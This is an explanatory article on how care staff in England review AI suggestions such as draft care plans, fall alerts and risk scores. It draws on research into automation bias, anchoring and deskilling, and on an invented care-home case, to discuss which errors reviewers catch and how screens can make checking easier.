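# Human review of AI suggestions in social care: how staff accept, reject and escalate them, and whether the check catches errors

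## What AI suggests in social care, and who checks it

Human review of AI suggestions in social care means that a member of staff checks an AI system's output before it affects someone's care. The system may draft a visit note, propose a change to a care plan, score a person's risk of falling or raise an alert in the night. Each of these is a *suggestion*, meaning an AI output that a member of staff must act on or put on record. The *reviewer* is the member of staff who decides what happens to it. The arrangement has a *human in the loop* if nothing takes effect until the reviewer has decided.

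Government guidance in England relies on this check. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), a web page for care providers published on 29 September, states that a member of care staff must review any care plan that AI has helped to write. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published on 20 November, is joint, non-statutory guidance from the two departments, mainly for councils. The value of the check depends a good deal on who does it and whether a reader could notice the error.

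### Care homes, home care and council social work

Social care helps people who need support with daily life because of age, disability or illness, and protects adults and children from abuse and neglect. Much of it is hands-on help with everyday tasks such as washing, dressing, meals, medicines and getting to the toilet. In England it is separate from the National Health Service, and private companies and charities provide most of it.

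A care home houses its residents and has staff in the building day and night. Home care workers visit people in their own homes, often briefly and as part of a round. Council social workers assess what adults need, arrange support, and look into reports of harm. In children's services, they help decide whether a child is safe at home. Councils in England assessed about 599,000 people for adult social care in the year to June 2025.

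These differences affect how easily staff can check a suggestion. A care home worker who doubts an alert can walk down the corridor and look. A home care worker sees the person only during a visit and may not return until that evening or the next week. A social worker may meet someone once and write the assessment days later from notes and a recording.

Lobont (2026), in *Clear the fog*, a blog post for the health think tank the Nuffield Trust, points out that most care providers are small and have no back-office staff to examine a product rigorously before they buy it. The Care Quality Commission's *Flux and fracture*, a summary of the English regulator's latest annual report, describes a growing number of small providers entering home care while care home beds concentrate in large homes. In a small home care agency, the same manager may well choose the software and check its output.

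### The reviewers

Care workers give the daily care, and in England they usually have no professional registration. New starters commonly work through the Care Certificate, a set of induction standards, but training varies beyond that. Learning Disability Today's *social care vacancy and turnover rates continue to fall* reports that 38% of care and support workers had a Level 2 qualification, roughly the standard of a school exam at sixteen, in 2024/25, down from 48% in 2018/19. The figure doesn't measure how observant or experienced a worker is, but it means a provider cannot assume that staff have much formal training in assessing a written record. Lobont also expects that many staff will feel they lack the digital skills to use AI tools well.

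Senior carers run shifts, often give out medicines and, in many homes, keep the care plans up to date. The registered manager is senior to them and is registered with the regulator as responsible for running the service. Social workers have the longest formal training of the four groups, with a degree or postgraduate qualification in social work, and are registered with a professional regulator. They are also the reviewers least likely to have seen the person receiving care that day.

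Care homes commonly run long day and night shifts, with fewer staff overnight. Home care workers spend most of their day alone, and they read and write records on a phone between visits. Managers and most social workers work closer to office hours, with on-call cover at other times. An AI suggestion that arrives outside office hours will therefore tend to reach a care worker or senior carer first.

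Skills for Care, the charity that collects the national workforce data, counted 1.59 million filled posts in adult social care in England in 2025/26 and a turnover rate of 23.6%, according to Tomorrow's Care's *The Care Workers' Charity Responds to Skills for Care's Latest Workforce Report*. Care Talk's *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to lowest level in a decade* reports a vacancy rate of 6.2% from the same research, or about 96,000 empty posts on any given day. That is the lowest rate since 2015/16 but still around three times the rate in the wider economy. Turnover affects review because a worker in their second week doesn't know a resident well enough to notice a mistake about her legs that someone who has helped her out of bed for two years would catch.

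The most recent large survey on workload is from Wales, where Cardiff University researchers surveyed 7,565 social care staff in 2026. Nation.Cymru's *One in four social care workers surveyed in Wales considering leaving sector* reports that a quarter were thinking of leaving, and 42% of that quarter said they were overworked. Among people in social work roles who were thinking of leaving, 59% gave workload as a reason. A care home worker described days without enough staff on shift, when "you're racing against the clock". Managers were overrepresented in the survey and younger workers underrepresented, so the percentages are a rough guide. When staff are this busy, every extra check takes time from someone waiting for help.

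### The tools, and what a wrong output looks like

Nobody has a good count of how many of these workers already review AI output. Lobont finds "a poor understanding of how, or if," providers are using it, and the health department's page describes many providers as still at an early stage. The digital tools that AI builds on are more common than AI itself. News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026) reports the government's figure that four in five care providers now keep digital records. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey*, 43% of providers had monitoring equipment with sensors, with or without AI, and 27% used no care technology.

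**Care planning and assessment.** Generative AI drafts care plans and assessments from existing records. Suppose a tool uses a month of daily notes to write in a resident's plan that she "walks independently with a frame". That was true for the first three weeks, but she then fell and now needs two people to help her stand. The sentence is fluent and plausible, and a new worker who follows it could injure her. A plan can also be too generic to suit the person, and the Department of Health and Social Care concedes that evidence for "truly personalised" AI care plans is limited.

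Councils use the same technology mostly on conversations and case files. According to News Anyway, the uses listed in the November guidance include transcribing and summarising case notes, translating, searching long case histories and looking for gaps in support. techUK, the trade body for technology suppliers, says most current applications in children's services are summaries of case records, transcripts of meetings and plain-language searches of existing data, and calls these tasks low-risk. That seems to understate the risk when a social worker bases a judgement about a child on a summary. A transcript that attributes a father's words to a mother also contains a serious error, however simple the tool.

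AI-backed sensors track movement, sound, breathing, heart rate or gait, and alert staff when the pattern looks dangerous. For example, a care home might put a device in each bedroom that listens for disturbance at night. The device can send an alert when someone drops a beaker, or miss a resident sliding quietly from the bed to the floor. Changing the alert threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. The health department's page describes such systems as having "the capability to think independently", which is a poor description of software that compares signals with patterns and can respond only to what its sensors pick up. The same page recommends acoustic monitoring partly because it reduces routine night checks that disturb people's sleep. Residents benefit from this, but those checks were also how staff would have found a fall that the device missed.

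**Facial pain assessment.** Some people, including many with advanced dementia, cannot say that they are in pain. A pain assessment tool analyses images of the face for muscle movements that indicate pain. The caregiver then completes a guided checklist of other signs, such as movements and sounds, and the software calculates an overall score. A man with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face, might score low even though his hip hurts badly. Errors can come from the image analysis or the caregiver's observations, so a caregiver who checks the score is partly checking their own entries.

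**Analytics** software searches many records for people at risk. The Association for Project Management's *How AI driven Norfolk project is transforming patient care* describes a Norfolk County Council programme that looks for combinations of more than 100 risk factors for falls and how often the records mention them. The first pilot used only adult social care records, so it could reach only people the council already knew, and it concentrated on residents with a predicted falls risk of 90% or more. For a second pilot, the council worked with a district council and added other data, such as who had help with their bins. A system of this kind could wrongly give a high score to a man who has recovered but whose notes still repeatedly mention an old hospital stay, or miss a woman at risk because she has never asked the council for anything.

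Staff at Peterborough council developed a chatbot called Hey Geraldine, which draws on the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist and had answered more than 1,200 questions when the November guidance came out. A colleague might ask it what equipment would help someone get in and out of the bath. If the question doesn't mention that the person has no strength in her left arm, the answer could be unsafe for her, even if it would be safe for most people. A reviewer may have no case record to compare the answer with.

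### Six kinds of error

Errors of the same few kinds recur across these tools, and they differ in how anyone could find them.

| Error | What has gone wrong | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The output contains something untrue | A plan says that a resident walks alone; she needs two people | Sometimes by reading, if it clashes with the rest of the text or with what the reviewer knows; otherwise in the source or with the person |
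| Omission | The output leaves out something important in the source | A summary drops the only mention of a choking episode | By going back to the source |
| Wrong person or speaker | The output attaches a fact or remark to someone else | A daughter's worry about money appears as her mother's | Sometimes by reading; otherwise in the recording, or from those present |
| Unmarked inference | The AI has concluded something and states it as though someone had said or recorded it | "Low in mood", when the person said only that she slept badly | The wording may raise a doubt; the source settles it |
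| False alarm | An alert or high score has no event or risk behind it | A dropped beaker triggers a fall alert | By going to the person |
| Missed event | Something happened, or a risk was there, and the system gave no sign | A resident slides to the floor in silence | By going to the person, or later, from the harm |

By reading the output alone, a reviewer can catch some false statements, some mix-ups between people and the occasional inference that sounds too clinical for the conversation it came from. This works mainly when the reviewer knows the person. A summary with an omission reads like a complete one, and a missed event produces no text to read. Omissions and missed events are the hardest errors for human review to catch because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself.

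Comparing a draft with the daily notes does not catch errors in the notes themselves. If a worker wrote down the wrong leg, a draft that copies the notes will match the record, and only the resident, or someone who looks at her leg, can correct the mistake.

Some suggestions are also harder to check than others. Staff can check a bedroom alert with a short walk, if someone is free to go. To check a draft assessment properly, a social worker would have to listen again to a conversation that may have lasted an hour. Staff may not be able to check a falls score on the day, because a man with a 90% risk may not have fallen by Friday even if the score was right.

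### From input to record

*Governance and guardrails for AI in care* (Murray, 2026), an article on the website of the care-software company Nourish Care, divides the process into inputs, AI suggestion, safety checks, human review and a "learning loop". The designers first decide which information the AI can use and what it must ignore. The AI then produces a suggestion with the relevant source text and a brief explanation. Automatic checks test whether the record supports the suggestion and whether the suggestion contradicts other outputs, and they remove duplicates and low-confidence items. A reviewer then decides what to do with the suggestion. An audit trail records the AI's inputs, its suggestion and the reviewer's action, and feedback from real use helps improve the system. The article is a supplier's account of good design and reports no test results.

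Even as a design, it is better at catching some errors than others. The support check searches the record for evidence behind each suggestion, which is a sensible way to find false statements. Finding omissions would require checking the record for information missing from the suggestion, and Murray does not list such a check. Removing low-confidence items should reduce false alarms, but some of the removed items may be right, and the reviewer will never see them.

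At Murray's review stage, the reviewer accepts, rejects or escalates the AI's suggestion. If the suggestion is text, the reviewer can also edit it. *Accepting* a suggestion means letting it take effect, or go on record, as it stands. *Editing* it means changing it before letting it through. *Rejecting* it means stopping it, by deleting the draft, dismissing the alert or setting the score aside. *Escalating* it means passing the decision to someone with more authority, knowledge or time, as when a care worker asks the senior on shift to look at a pain score that seems too low. A rejection is always an *override*, meaning a decision that departs from what the AI suggested. An edit is an override only if it changes the substance, so correcting the spelling of a name doesn't count.

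These definitions fit alerts less well than drafts. A worker accepts an alert by going to see the person, which is also how they check it. A worker who silences the alert on a phone without going has rejected it, whatever the button is called.

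## Why people miss errors in work they are asked to check

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and many of the later experiments took place in medicine. Most of them measure *over-reliance*, when people accept a suggestion they should have questioned. The opposite failure is *under-reliance*, when people reject a suggestion that was right. Skilled and careful people do both, for several reasons that can operate at once.

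### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong prompt. For example, a senior carer might withhold a resident's painkiller because the medicines software wrongly warns of a clash with another drug. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. The same carer might give a drug that does clash because the screen showed no warning. "Omission" here means the person's lapse, not something the AI left out of a draft.

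Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both mistakes in one experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Every patient's list included one drug that the patient should not have. For three patients, the system warned about that drug. For another three, it gave no warnings, and the students knew that it wouldn't. For the remaining three, it did not warn about the harmful drug but did warn about a safe one.

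| What the system did | Cases in which students missed the harmful drug | Cases in which students withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal, but faulty ones left them worse off than no alerts, because students who expected a warning were less likely to find the harmful drug themselves. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open from the alert, but this general instruction evidently gave little protection. The students were not yet experts, though, and missed about half the harmful drugs even without alerts.

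Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested score that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct scores from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, so the figures don't predict what would happen with a real product.

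Clinicians also make this mistake outside simulations. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that software had misread as showing an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### The effort of going back to the source

Accepting a draft care plan may take one tap. To check the line "walks independently with a frame", a care worker has to open the daily notes, read back to the record of a fall and decide which entry is right. If the draft is wrong, she then has to retype the plan. Most of the time the draft will be correct, and her checking will change nothing.

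The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when this took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer.

That experiment varied the effort of fixing an error, but in care work, finding the error usually takes longer than fixing it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI output more often when it is harder to confirm independently. If the same holds in social care, reviewers will be most likely to accept a summary without checking it properly when the case file is long, because they have the most to check.

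### Starting from a fluent draft

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A social worker who writes an assessment from scratch has to decide what belongs in it. If she starts with a complete draft, she is more likely to look for reasons to change it than to ask what belongs there. Fluent, confident wording could make this worse, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested the effect of fluency directly.

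Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a situation close to that of a care worker checking a draft note. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the replies contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before sending it. The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, so at best about a third of them corrected a given error. The experiment measured how often doctors missed errors, but it cannot show whether anchoring, haste or trust caused them to do so.

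Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, takes the more usual view that omissions are harder to spot. The four errors in Biro's study are too few to settle the question. A patient's message also takes only a few seconds to reread, far less than a month of daily notes.

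People seem to catch more errors when the text itself looks wrong. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, which makes the reader stop. Language models' errors rarely stand out in this way.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch visible and hidden errors, though in computer code rather than social care. Thirty-six people did programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect or code that visibly failed. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Recordings of their eye movements and actions help to explain how. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others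 found evidence of it but misread it. A social care reviewer could likewise check a draft, honestly tell her manager she had done so, and still have missed an error.

Anchoring may weaken if people decide for themselves first. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification before they saw the AI's answer. Members of the public then switched to a wrong AI answer at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, at 3.9%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic program in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. These losses are far smaller than those of Dratsch's radiologists, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. A designer can at least change the order in which people see things.

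### Time pressure

The literature generally supports the expectation that tired and hurried staff miss more errors. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and limited time among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds being at the end of a shift and handling several tasks at once.

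The experimental evidence is weaker than these lists suggest. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students with a dose calculation during some cases and included almost three times as much information in others. Neither change affected how often the students followed wrong alerts or missed harmful drugs. However, a single interruption in a quiet simulation puts less strain on people than serving breakfast in a care home that is two staff short.

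Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described checking less when they were rushed or thought the task unimportant. One said, "If I am really busy, I might not even realize" that it was happening. Such interviews can't show how many errors got through, but they suggest that busy reviewers may be unreliable judges of their own checking. Care staff in Wales reported workloads that could easily cause the same problem.

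### Loss of skill

Checking work draws on the same knowledge as doing it. Writing many assessments teaches a social worker to notice when one never mentions money. If software drafts her next two hundred, she may become slower to notice that kind of gap.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out adenomas. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary by a gastroenterologist (Zhou, 2025), the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

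Zhou lists good reasons for caution. The two groups of patients differed, and although the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, others probably remained. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much doctors find. The doctors had an average of 28 years of experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. If AI caused the fall, it may have done so by changing how the doctors looked at the images. Zhou mentions a separate study in which viewers' eyes moved less across the image when AI was marking growths for them.

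A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such fall. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant. The margins of error are compatible with a small loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The result deserves at least as much weight as the better-known Polish one because Pedersen and colleagues planned the comparison in advance and followed the same doctors through all three periods.

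Both studies concern a visual skill that doctors practise on every patient. Writing a good assessment is a different kind of skill, and staff might stop practising it if software drafts everything for them.

### Rare errors and the paradox of a better tool

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people looking for a target in a series of images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Training doesn't remove the effect; *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

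People miss errors partly because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses of rare targets to mind wandering. These misses are also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together, and that only one raised detection. That remedy used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms.

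As an AI tool makes fewer errors, reviewers catch a smaller share of them. A reliable tool can also lead reviewers to check less carefully. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues examined the AI's work at first and then relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

As a rough illustration, suppose a tool drafts 1,000 notes and reviewers miss errors at the same rates as the people in Wolfe's experiment, which is a generous assumption. If the tool gets half the drafts wrong, reviewers catch 465 of the 500 errors and miss 35. If it gets 1% wrong, they catch seven of the ten errors and miss three. The *catch rate*, meaning the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers correct, reject or escalate, falls from 93% to 70%, but the more accurate tool is still safer because far fewer errors get past the reviewers.

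After months of good drafts, a manager may assume that reviewers will catch any errors, and so start using the tool for riskier decisions or drop another safeguard such as the night round. This is dangerous because by then each reviewer is reading about 140 drafts for every error caught and has little practice at recognising one. The remaining errors are probably also harder to see, since users tend to report the obvious mistakes and developers fix them. Reading a note is a different task from searching an image, so the actual miss rates could be higher or lower than Wolfe's.

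### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes rely too much on suggestions, but they also reject correct ones, so telling staff to be more suspicious is not enough. When the students in Lyell's study saw a correct warning, they overrode it and prescribed the harmful drug in 8.3% of cases. A care worker who dismisses a high pain score because the resident "always pulls that face" may be making the same mistake.

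Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. On this scale, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

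When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

In one experiment in the collection, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI's help. They would have scored 73% by accepting every suggestion, so on balance their overrides made them less accurate. With the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Over-reliance and under-reliance may therefore both happen because the reviewer cannot tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

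Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they pooled 420 papers and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with their earlier result is reassuring, but the new figures are less certain than the number of papers suggests.

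English guidance requires a person to review AI-written care plans, so comparing people who use the tool with people working alone is more relevant to practice in social care. That comparison favours using the tool, but it doesn't show that a reviewer will stop the tool's mistakes.

Low use of AI does not necessarily show under-reliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. But the doctors had to put their own questions to the model, so some may never have received the good answer they appeared to ignore. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites more encouraging later work, including a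 trial that found a modest improvement and studies that suggest larger benefits when doctors are also trained in AI.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health staff in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so drafts often went unused because staff didn't need them.

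### What may differ for a care worker

None of the individual experiments described here involved care workers. The participants were students, doctors, people writing code, cadets and members of the public, and many worked on invented cases. A care worker often knows the resident well and will have to face them if the plan is wrong.

Automation bias may depend on reviewers' expertise and their stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, and where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. Five of the nine studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the task. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a clinical trial, looked for signs that doctors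 were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. The researchers could not reliably tell those notes from the notes of doctors who had worked without the chatbot.

A worker who knows the resident well is therefore probably in the same position as the people identifying birds, at least for things she sees daily, such as how the resident walks or eats. She has less of an advantage when checking a falls score built from a hundred risk factors, or a summary of a hospital stay she knows nothing about.

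*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior and non-specialist clinicians agree with wrong AI output more often. They may also gain the most from good output. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. In a care home with high turnover, new and agency staff will often have the most reason to use a suggestion and be the least able to see that it is wrong.

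Familiarity with a resident can also mislead staff. A worker who has heard a resident shout most nights may ignore the alert on the night the resident has fallen, when a newcomer would have gone to look.

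## Showing a suggestion so that staff can judge it

The effort a check takes depends partly on what the screen shows. A reviewer can judge a suggestion quickly if she can see what the tool proposes, what would change in the person's care, and the exact entries the proposal is based on, with their dates and authors. She also needs to know what the tool did not look at and which statements it inferred.

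### An invented case: two falls in a week

This is an invented case. Mrs Hale is 84 and lives in a care home. Under her care plan, she gets up from her bed or chair by herself and walks with a frame and one care worker beside her. On Friday 4 September, a senior carer wrote in the daily notes that the GP had started her on a blood pressure tablet and that she had taken the first one that evening. On Monday morning a care worker found her on the floor by her bed and wrote, "Says she came over dizzy when she got up." On Thursday she fell again as she got up from an armchair to go to tea. Neither fall injured her.

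The next day, the home's care-planning software proposes that two people help her to walk instead of one. The proposal does not mention the tablet. Some blood pressure tablets make people dizzy when they stand, so the tablet may well explain both falls, and somebody should ask the GP about it. If staff only change the plan, she will keep taking the tablet and will have to wait until two staff are free whenever she wants to walk.

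A poor screen for this suggestion might show only "Mobility has deteriorated. Increase to 2:1 assistance when mobilising. Confidence: 94%", with a button underneath. At handover, the reviewer probably heard about the falls, so the suggestion would match what she already knows, and nothing on the screen would make her think of the tablet.

### Source entries, marked changes and labels

A better screen would put the source entries next to the proposal, with the date, time and author of each. A reviewer who reads "came over dizzy when she got up" has a reason to doubt that weak legs are the trouble, and she can see whom to ask about it. A link to the notes is a weaker substitute. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of AI search in which people rarely clicked on the source links.

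The length of the passage matters too. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people judged the passages that two systems offered as evidence for AI answers. One system picked out the supporting text, and the other returned search results. Participants thought the supporting text was the right length 82% of the time, far more often than the search results. But a passage can also be too short, like one that named a police officer as involved in an incident without making clear whether he had used force. In Mrs Hale's case, "found on floor by bed" would be accurate but would leave out the important half of the entry.

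Even an accurate extract may not support the statement beside it. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that readers can follow a citation to the source but must still decide whether it supports the sentence, and that the citation does not show them which sentences are doubtful. The two fall entries are evidence that Mrs Hale fell, but not that her walking has got worse.

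Marking the changes against the current plan would expose another problem. If the screen shows "walking: one person → two people" and, below it, "getting up: no change", the reviewer may notice that the suggestion adds help with walking, although both of Mrs Hale's falls happened as she stood up. Deletions need marking too, because a tool that rewrites a whole plan can drop the line about her walk to the garden after lunch, and nothing in the new version will show that it is missing.

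*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, collected concerns from suppliers, sector bodies and a meeting of 54 people, mostly from councils. Contributors worried that, once a tool does more than transcribe, it can be hard to tell the person's own words from the AI's inferences and the practitioner's conclusions. They also asked how a record should show that AI helped with the draft but a practitioner made the judgement. Lacey says the briefing is not formal research, so it cannot show how often this confusion happens.

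Three labels would help staff a great deal: what the resident said, what the AI inferred and what staff concluded. "Came over dizzy" is what Mrs Hale said, according to a care worker's record. "Mobility has deteriorated" is the AI's inference. The space for staff conclusions should stay empty until a member of staff fills it in. If the AI assigns the labels, however, it can get them wrong, and a false "resident said" label would be worse than no label. The screen should therefore show the recorded words behind anything it presents as speech.

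Wording can hide an inference too. "Deteriorated" sounds like the result of an assessment, while "fell twice this week" plainly reports events. "Increase to 2:1 assistance when mobilising" takes longer to understand than "two people help her when she walks", particularly for an agency worker on a first shift. Murray lists wording, defaults and missing context among the risks that come from a product's design and not from the AI model alone.

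All of this has to work on a phone held in a corridor. A desktop screen can show the draft and the source side by side, but a phone has to put one above the other, and staff may not read whatever comes last. The change to the person's care should come first, then the few entries that matter most, with the remaining detail one tap away. Labels should use words as well as colours, because colours are hard to tell apart in a dim bedroom and some staff have trouble telling them apart in any light.

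An alert needs less information. For a bedroom sensor, the useful facts are the room, what the sensor detected and when, and whether anyone has been in since. The phrase "high fall probability" gives the care worker nothing to compare with what she finds.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

Murray recommends a brief explanation with every suggestion, and most designers would probably agree. The evidence is less favourable than one might expect.

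For the best-known experiments, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose examples so that the AI was about as accurate as the people. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer with a confidence score were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

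The totals were nearly identical because explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. This raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it by about as much when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were obvious enough to make people wary.

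Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the reasons for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with uncertain answers less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. People also need to be able to work out a better answer for their doubt to be useful.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped in some conditions. In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it had chosen, while others also saw its route as a highlighted line. On easy and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference. On the largest mazes, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a line is much less work than solving the maze. Written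 directions ("left, up, right") took as much work to check as solving the maze and did no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line changed colour wherever it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

Testing with mazes favours explanations, since anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Errors in reasoning about a resident's falls are seldom so easy to see. Still, the two sets of results are consistent if explanations help only when they reduce the effort of checking.

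In a newer study with similar results, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult questions with answers from a fictional language model, adding an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Explanations and sources each made people more confident in their final answers, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of whether the display is helping her.

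Showing people more detail about a suggestion does not always change what they do with it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a display that broke AI answers and research papers into separate claims. It showed which of the answer's claims had no support and which of the papers' claims the answer had left out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text using this display and a version with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with the detailed display but did not edit its text more heavily. Many found the extra information cluttered, especially when time was short. These were trained researchers working on scholarly text, and a care worker checking a suggestion on a phone between call bells has less time than they did.

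For Mrs Hale, "two falls in a week suggest declining mobility and a higher risk of injury" is a persuasive explanation. It is fluent and reasonable, but a reviewer could test it only by going back to the notes. The time and place of each fall, with the wording from the notes, would be shorter and more useful.

### When a percentage means something

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the tool is right. Out of 200 suggestions scored at 90%, about 180 should be correct. Software does not produce calibrated scores automatically, so somebody has to compare the scores with outcomes. The model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews gave poorly calibrated scores at first, which they corrected using a separate set of reviews with known answers.

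People did well in that experiment with a calibrated confidence score and no explanation, which is a reasonable argument for showing the score. But everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw the score, so the experiment cannot show how much the score contributed.

The screen should also show what the number means. The 94% on Mrs Hale's screen could be the chance that she falls again, the chance that two-person help is right for her, or the chance that the text matches the notes. A reviewer is likely to assume it is the chance that two-person help is right. If the number is a prediction, the screen should also show the period it covers, since a 90% risk of falling within a month calls for a different decision from a 90% risk within two years.

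A confidence score can be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose 150 of those 200 suggestions concern long-standing residents, and 144 of them are right, while the other 50 concern new residents, and only 36 are right. A score of 90% is calibrated overall, but it should be 72% for new residents, whom staff know least well. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) warns that confidence estimates may also be unreliable on cases unlike the training data. A score worked out on hospital notes may mean little for notes written by care workers.

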